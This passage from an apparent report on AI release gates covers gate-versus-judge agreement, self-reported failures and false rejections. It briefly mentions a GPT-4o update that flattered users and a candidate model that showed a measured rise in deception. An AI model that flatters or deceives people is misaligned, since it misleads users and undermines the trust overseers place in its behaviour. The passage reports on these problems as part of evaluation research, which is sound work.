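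A separate study of 60 cases compared the gate's verdicts with those of a language model acting as judge. Their agreement was 0.13, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Maiorano explains that the judge was given only the text of the answers, so it could not detect delays or requests sent to the wrong agent. But the judge also flagged poor answers that the gate had passed. The low agreement is therefore a reason to use both, and it suggests that meeting the five thresholds does not ensure good answers.

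### Rejected releases and self-reported failures

None of these cases has a proper control group. An A/B test compares two versions of a model, but a developer would have to put similar series of candidates through different gates to measure a gate's value. OpenAI's decisions of 2025 and 2026 involved different models, different tests and very different public pressure, so comparing them cannot establish how much the new procedures helped.

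The developers also wrote most of the accounts themselves. Their admissions of error are fairly credible, because they embarrass the company. Claims that a new process has fixed the problem deserve more caution. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in protest in 2026. In an essay quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson says that AI companies are not being nearly careful enough. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* summarises the main complaint as a habit of fixing problems only after they emerge. Robinson knew how OpenAI prepared its reports, though this criticism does not show that any particular report was wrong. Outside checks can add to the developers' accounts. Singh reports that in October 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation,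 found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

Published failures are also a biased sample. Users' complaints helped expose the flattery and the stray Thai characters. A slight decline that nobody noticed would not have led to an investigation or a report.

False rejections are even harder to see, because nobody uses the rejected model. Suppose a company prepares 20 updates, two of them harmful, and its expert testers feel uneasy about both harmful updates and six of the good ones. Blocking every update they felt uneasy about would prevent both bad releases but also stop six good ones. OpenAI has described one occasion when testers' unease came before a bad release, the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but not how often its testers felt the same about updates that turned out well. Ignoring their unease was clearly a mistake in that case, but without that number nobody can say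 how much weight it should have had.

A developer can look for false rejections without releasing anything by running new tests on rejected candidates, as Cai and colleagues did with small changes to an agent. For a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, the developer could learn this way whether chance had inflated the measured rise in deception, but not whether the tests measure deception as users would experience it. A developer that suspects its model of deceiving people has good reason not to release it to find out.
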